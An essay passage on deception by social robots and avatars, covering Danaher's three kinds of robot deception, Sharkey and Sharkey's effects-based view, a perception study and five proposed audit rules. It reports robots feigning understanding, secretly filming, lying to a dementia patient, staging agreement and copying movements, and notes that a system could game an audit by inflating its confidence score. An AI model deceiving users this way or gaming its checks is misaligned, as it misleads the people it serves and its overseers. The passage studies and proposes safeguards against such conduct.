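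The definition may also not cover an avatar that copies its listener's head movements. If copying works at all, it may make people like the avatar more without causing a false belief that anyone could state and check. A rule about copying therefore needs some justification besides honesty.

Sahbane and colleagues tested two ways of preventing deception in simple simulated games. One removes the signaller's influence on the other player during training. The shop robot would get no credit for making customers wait, so it would learn to give the gesture that matched its state. But this also removes any reward for helpful influence, such as teaching. The signaller learned nothing in a game where it could score only by influencing the other player's bet.

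The other method, called shielding, checks whether a strategy is deceptive before letting the program adopt it. It found the best honest strategy in both games. However, each game lasted one round and had few enough situations for a program to check them all, while a robot in a shop would meet far too many. Shielding also needs to start with a strategy already known to be safe.

### Three things a robot can deceive people about

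The philosopher John Danaher covers behaviour explicitly in his account of deception by robots. For Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, a robot deceives people when it gives a signal that violates the expectations people normally have of such signals, and this serves some ulterior end. The signal can be speech, appearance or behaviour, and the end can be the robot's own or that of a third party, such as its manufacturer. He distinguishes three kinds:

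- *External state deception* concerns the world outside the robot. A guide robot might point to an exit that is locked.
- *Superficial state deception* suggests an ability or inner state that the robot lacks, for example when it nods without having understood.
- *Hidden state deception* conceals an ability or inner state that the robot has. In an example Danaher takes from Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues (2017), in *Averting Robot Eyes*, a robot looks away from someone while a hidden camera continues to record them.

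Danaher thinks robots that deceive people about the world should be held to the same ethical rules as humans who do so. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on informed consent, gives a reason for more caution with robots. People may assume that a robot has looked up its information online and is therefore less likely to be wrong than a person relying on memory. The same false signal could then mislead more people if it came from a robot.

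Danaher's most disputed claim is that superficial state deception is usually not deception. People can't observe each other's feelings directly, so they judge them by behaviour. He argues that they should judge robots the same way, so if a robot consistently behaves as though it cares about someone, that person is justified in treating its care as genuine. He calls this view ethical behaviourism, and it is a claim about evidence, not about whether robots really have feelings.

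A single cue is not enough evidence, however. Painting eyes on a robot does not show that it can see, but someone could check whether its gaze follows people around the room, or whether it can describe their clothes. People who doubt that a robot could ever care about anyone can also use this test. The avatar that nodded on a timer fails it, because its nods had no connection with what the person had said. *Criticizing Danaher’s Approach to Superficial State Deception* objects that Danaher presents ethical behaviourism as an ethical theory without considering whether such displays are right or wrong.

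Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious kind, especially in companion robots. A company that sells a robot as a friend or carer invites people to expect a friend's loyalty, so using the robot to spy on them is a betrayal. People expect much less loyalty from a robot that only makes coffee. He recommends asking whose purposes a robot's signals serve, and names this question after Cyrano de Bergerac, who wooed a woman by writing letters in another man's name. Customers at the Osaka bakery could not have answered it fully, because they did not know a voice actor was speaking through the robot.

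The robot with the averted eyes is also an example of dishonest anthropomorphism, the use of human-like features in ways that mislead people. People automatically expect a robot that looks away to stop seeing them, as a person would, and may relax while it films them. *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (Leong and Selinger, 2019) classifies the forms of dishonest anthropomorphism and the harm each can cause, building on Kaminski and colleagues' principle of honest anthropomorphism. According to Danaher, Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they differ from people. He agrees about the camera, but thinks that calling both emotional displays and hidden cameras "dishonest anthropomorphism" wrongly treats them as the same problem.

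### Deception that nobody intended

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that deception does not require intention. A moth whose colouring hides it from birds deceives them without meaning to. Some care homes give people with dementia baby dolls designed as children's toys. Many come to believe that the doll is a real baby, and some give up their own bed for it. Sharkey and Sharkey conclude that anyone who believes a present-day robot cares about them has been deceived, whatever its makers intended.

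This conflicts with Danaher's view, although Sharkey and Sharkey's paper argues against other philosophers. They judge such deception by its likely effects and do not consider all of it wrong. They accept that a robot seal can comfort people, but worry that people might neglect their human relationships, tell a robot secrets that a company can use, or trust it with decisions it is not capable of making.

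Under this approach, an investigator would not need to find out what the developers wanted. Judging deception only by its results could seem unfair to developers, since almost any machine may mislead someone. Sharkey and Sharkey partly answer this by holding developers and sellers responsible for harm they should have foreseen. For sensitive uses, such as the care of children or frail older people, they would ban a robot unless its maker could provide convincing evidence that it benefits people's wellbeing. They compare this to the evidence drug companies have to provide.

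### How people judge deceptive robots

*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary people distinguish Danaher's three kinds of robot deception. Each of 498 people recruited online read one short story about a robot.

| Kind of deception | Story | How people judged it |
|---|---|---|
| External state | A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon | Deceptive, but they generally approved |
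| Superficial state | A robot in a shop complains of sore muscles while helping to carry a couch, and a worried colleague replaces it | About as deceptive, and they did not approve |
| Hidden state | A cleaning robot secretly films a guest in a holiday home | The most deceptive and the least approved |

People who read about the secret filming often said someone other than the robot was involved in the deception. The results match Danaher's view that hidden state deception is the worst kind, but they do not support his claim that superficial state deception is mostly not deception, because people found the robot's complaints about as deceptive as the lie about the husband.

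However, there was only one story for each kind of deception, and the stories differed in other ways. The care robot lied to spare a woman grief, while the cleaning robot invaded a guest's privacy. People may have been judging the kindness or harm in each story as much as the type of deception. The care and shop robots also deceived people by speaking, while the cleaning robot did so by secretly filming. A fairer comparison would keep the robot and its motive the same and change only what it was deceptive about.

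### Five candidate rules

The five rules in the table draw on these definitions and the experiments on robots and avatars. They are proposals, not an existing standard. Each comes with a test that an independent auditor could run.

| Rule | Test | Sign of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Displays should match the machine's real state and abilities | Talk nonsense to it, or check its recordings after it looks away | It still nods, or it is still filming |
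| Companies should disclose a human operator | Cut the link to the operator | A robot that people thought was autonomous can no longer hold a conversation |
| Timing should not feign confidence | Compare the speed of its answers with their accuracy | People follow its quick answers more, but these are no more accurate |
| Companies should label staged agreement | Give the persuading machine bad arguments | The other machine still agrees on cue |
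| Companies should disclose copying or switch it off | Replace the copied movements with another person's | People make different choices |

An auditor can also measure the influence of any cue by switching it on for some people and off for others at random:

influence = share who choose an option with the cue − share who choose it without the cue

A cue can influence people strongly and still be honest. A guide robot that points to a safe exit may, and should, change where nearly everyone goes. The auditor therefore needs to know both how much a cue changes people's choices and whether it is true. False cues that change many choices are the most urgent to fix.

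To check whether a cue is true, the auditor first has to find out what people think it means. One way is to show recordings of the robot to people like its intended users and ask them what it is doing. Evans and colleagues' proposed standard for statements could then apply to behaviour. A display would be negligent if it was unacceptably likely to mislead people and the company should have been able to tell.

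The auditor can check a robot's nods by comparing how often it nods when it has understood and when it has not. Suppose it understands 90% of the sentences people say to it. If it nods after 95% of the sentences it understands and 93% of those it doesn't, a nod raises the probability that it has understood from 90% to only 90.2%. If it instead nods after only 5% of the sentences it doesn't understand, a nod raises the probability to 99.4%.

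The robot's confidence score is a poor measure of whether it has understood. A company could make the robot pass a test based on that score by adjusting the software to count almost everything as understood, much as an AI system could satisfy an honesty rule by believing convenient falsehoods. Checking whether the robot's replies answer the questions is safer.

The rule on human operators would have applied to the Osaka bakery. Disclosure matters because customers may tell a machine things they would not tell a stranger, and may judge what robots can do by what a human operator can do. A company could meet the rule with a small sign saying that a person sometimes speaks through the robot. Cutting the robot's link to its operator would not catch an operator who only steps in occasionally, so the auditor should also check the company's staffing records.

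Feigned doubt can mislead people as much as feigned confidence. The Swedish students sided with their robot less often when it seemed unsure, even though its answers were correct. In an ordinary lesson, a robot that feigned doubt could lead students to reject correct answers. A robot that always pauses for the same length of time to let people finish speaking would satisfy the rule.

When a second machine is staged to agree with the one doing the persuading, its label has to state that it is there to help the persuader. Yuu's label in the conversation about healthy eating identified it only as software.

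Even unscripted agreement between machines can look like better evidence than it is. If *n* robots are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging their estimates is as informative as averaging those of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent robots. Three robots that run the same model might have a correlation of 0.9, which makes them worth about 1.07 independent robots. A person who sees three machines agree is then getting little more than one opinion, and a label could explain that they share the same software.

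The rule on copying is based less on honesty than on people's ability to resist influence, since they cannot allow for copying they do not notice. Copying is better switched off by default, and companies would probably lose little by this, because copying had no clear benefit in the strictest experiment.

A small test could easily miss a modest influence. An auditor would need about 1,560 people with the cue and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share who choose a product. A company should therefore not pass an audit just because a test with 40 people found no significant difference.

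Evans and colleagues suggest that some organisations could certify AI systems and others could judge complaints about what those systems say. For behaviour, certification would probably matter more, because people rarely complain about a cue they have not noticed.

### Expressive robots as performers

One objection to such rules is that many people treat an expressive robot as a performer. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares technological illusions to stage magic. The designer and the user create the illusion together, and users may enjoy it without being fooled. If so, a robot that looks delighted to see someone is no more dishonest than an actor.

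Sharkey and Sharkey agree that this can be true of people who know something about robots, but think it is less likely to be true of young children or older people whose mental abilities have declined. In the necklace game, for example, some of the children who changed a bead when the robot looked sad may have thought it was sad.

People who enjoy a robot's tricks may still trust it less. For *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built a robot arm that imitates the ice cream sellers who tease customers by whisking the cone away. The arm held an imitation cone on a 55-centimetre rod. Each of 91 participants, who did not know to expect tricks, took the cone from the robot twice. Once the robot simply handed it over, and once it first kept the cone out of reach with five tricks, such as bouncing it from side to side or swinging it away in a large arc.

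People found the tricks more enjoyable and engaging than the plain handover, but they trusted the robot less and felt less safe. They may have felt less safe because a rod was swinging near their hands, not because of the deception. Even so, the drop in trust fits the bottle game, in which some players accepted a robot's feint as fair but trusted it less afterwards.

The rules could make an exception for performance when the audience can recognise it and nobody has to rely on it for a real decision. This would cover the ice cream routine, because the customer always gets the cone in the end. It would not cover a shop robot that looks disappointed when a customer picks the cheaper box, because the display could affect what customers buy even if most of them realise that the robot is acting.

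A deeper version of the objection, which Danaher attributes to Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, is that emotional displays help people and robots coordinate, regardless of what anyone believes the robot feels. When a robot smiles to invite someone to go first, the smile works if the person goes first and the robot waits. This is a good reason not to treat every robotic smile as false, but it does not excuse a robot that gives this smile and then drives into the person's path.

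### Whether disclosure weakens the effect

Another objection is that telling people about an influence may not protect them from it. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* uses the term "partial deception" for when people respond emotionally to a machine even though they know what it is. They may hesitate to hurt it or begin to care for it, often without noticing its effect on them.

Several experiments suggest that people follow a machine even when they know it is one. The Heidelberg students knew they were following bots, and the Stanford students knew a computer controlled the figure that copied them. Advice to cheat still worked when people were told it came from an AI system.

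In these experiments, researchers told participants that the other party was a machine, but not how it was trying to influence them. The responses of the eight Stanford students who noticed the copying might have hinted at the effect of knowing, but the researchers left them out of the analysis. A direct test would randomly assign people to talk to an avatar that copied them without their knowledge, the same avatar after being told about the copying, or an avatar that did not copy them. If copying changed the uninformed group's choices, researchers could then judge whether disclosure worked. It would have failed if the informed group made the same choices as the uninformed group, and removed the effect if they chose like the people who were not copied.

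Disclosure can be valuable even if it doesn't weaken a cue's effect, because it lets people leave or ask for the cue to be switched off. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) propose that before a machine uses human-like features to influence people, it should discuss with them its aims, the methods it may use, who else has an interest and what could go wrong. This might suit a companion that someone will live with for years, but few people would accept such a long discussion when buying bread.

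Babel and colleagues also divide machines into four levels according to what they claim about themselves:

- Level 0 machines claim nothing human, like a plain robot vacuum cleaner.
- Level 1 machines have human-like features but make clear that they are only machines.
- Level 2 machines act as though they had aims of their own, and do not correct people who believe it.
- Level 3 machines claim to have emotions, desires or a lasting self.

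They want level 1 to be the norm, and would allow level 3 only in rare cases, such as persuading someone not to take their own life. But they doubt that a tutor or companion would work as well if it kept saying it was just a robot. Sharkey and Sharkey also doubt that constant reminders would stop people becoming attached to a robot, and think the reminders might spoil the comfort it gives.

Companies may also have a commercial reason to avoid level 1. Babel and colleagues describe an experiment in which a Nao robot tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. The robot was significantly more effective when it said it would be happy if they used its guess than when it referred to its computer vision system. A robot can make a similar claim without words by looking sad when someone disagrees.

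### Honest robots that are easy to read

Very strict rules could make robots harder to understand. A robot arm may exaggerate its reach to show which bottle it will pick up, and a robot with cameras on all sides might turn its head before changing direction, even though it doesn't need to look. A rule that allowed only mechanically necessary movements would ban both, and people would be more likely to misjudge where the robot was going.

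In their proposed framework, Babel and colleagues classify even a silent robot as claiming to be human-like if it moves in a way that communicates a goal, and they treat such claims as a form of deception. By that standard, such movement would be slightly deceptive even when everything people concluded from it was true. It makes more sense to judge a movement by whether people's conclusions from it are true. A head turn passes this test if the robot then goes that way, whether or not it needed to look.

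Removing every expressive feature would not prevent false beliefs either. As Babel and colleagues note, people give names to robot vacuum cleaners, and movement alone can make an object seem to have intentions. If a robot stood still and showed nothing, customers might think that it was listening, or that it was switched off while it was recording them. A robot that tilts its head only when it has failed to understand is more honest than one that never moves, because customers can tell when to repeat the question or find a clerk.
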